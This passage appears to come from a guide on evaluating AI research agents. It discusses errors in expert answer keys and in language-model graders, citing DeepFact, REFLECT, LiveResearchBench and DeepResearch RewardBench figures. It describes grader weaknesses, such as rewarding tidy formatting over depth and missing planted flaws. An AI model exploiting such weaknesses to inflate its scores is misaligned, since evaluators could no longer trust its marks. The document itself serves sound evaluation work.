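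### Mistakes in the answer key

All these measures assume that the answer key is right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how often experts make mistakes when they write one. PhD-level specialists judged whether individual claims were correct in reports that AI research agents had written on questions from each specialist's own field. A quarter of the claims were hidden checks whose answers the researchers already knew. Working alone, the specialists got only 60.8% of these right.

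The 60.8% figure is surprisingly low, but it mostly reflects how well the specialists caught planted errors and is not a general rate of expert accuracy. Of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set, 120 contained a planted error, which is another form of the same balance problem. Someone who rejected every claim would have been correct on about 84% of them, if any kind of rejection counted as correct.

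The team then let experts revise the key. A program checked each claim and had to submit its evidence when its verdict differed from the key. The expert compared this evidence with the reasons already on record and changed the answer only if the program's case was stronger. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after one round of review, 85.3% after two and 90.9% after three. The programs also improved from round to round, so repeated review doesn't explain the whole gain.

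Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time. The three rounds of review accounted for about a third of the experts' effort on the test set, and each took less time than the one before.

Checking a festival's date takes much less expertise than checking a claim about control theory, but the same procedure would work. When an agent's answer differs from the key, someone should recheck the evidence before marking the agent wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss any mistake that the agent and the key share. In the exchanges that Huang and colleagues analysed, no expert who started out wrong ended up right when the program was also wrong. So the reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the answers that match the key.

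Mistakes in the answer key are worst when they favour one kind of source. Suppose a test has 50 cases in which the town hall's date is correct and 50 in which the listings site's date is correct. If a researcher wrongly copies the listings site's date into the key for ten of the cases where the town hall is correct, a perfect agent scores 90%, and an agent that always trusts the listings site rises from 50% to 60%.

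### Mistakes by the grader

Developers often use a language model to grade answers, because people are slow and expensive. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested 14 such graders on research agents' work. They inserted one specific flaw into a copy of each piece of work and checked whether the grader scored the original higher. The flaw was in the reasoning in 140 pairs, in the use of tools in 132 and in the final report in 200.

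The best grader for each category detected 45.7% of the reasoning flaws, 54.5% of the tool flaws and 47.5% of the report flaws. These results are poor, but a rate below 50% doesn't mean that a grader did worse than guessing. To detect a flaw, a grader had to score the original strictly higher than the flawed version, so one that missed every flaw and gave both versions equal scores would get 0%.

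Graders did better when they judged one step or passage at a time. With a list of criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 32.5% of the flaws when it judged whole reports and 56.9% when it judged passages. Wang, Ming and colleagues similarly found in *LiveResearchBench* that a model asked for a single overall rating agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Once models had judged a report good overall, they rarely examined it in detail.

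Most of this difficulty is avoidable for the cherry festival, because the grader only has to compare a short answer with the key and can also have a list of the wrong dates. Shah and Ozgur used a grader like this and chose an Anthropic model to mark answers by OpenAI's models, so that no model marked its own work.

Grading the agent's explanation is harder. The grader might have to decide whether the agent noticed that three listings shared an origin, or explained why the town hall's page was out of date. The grader should answer each as a separate yes-or-no question, and a person should check a sample of its answers.

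Graders can also have the weakness the test is meant to detect. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) lists mistaking tidy organisation for depth among the errors that model graders make. Before trusting a grader, the designer could give it the same explanation twice, once as plain sentences and once with headings and bullet points, and see whether the mark changes.
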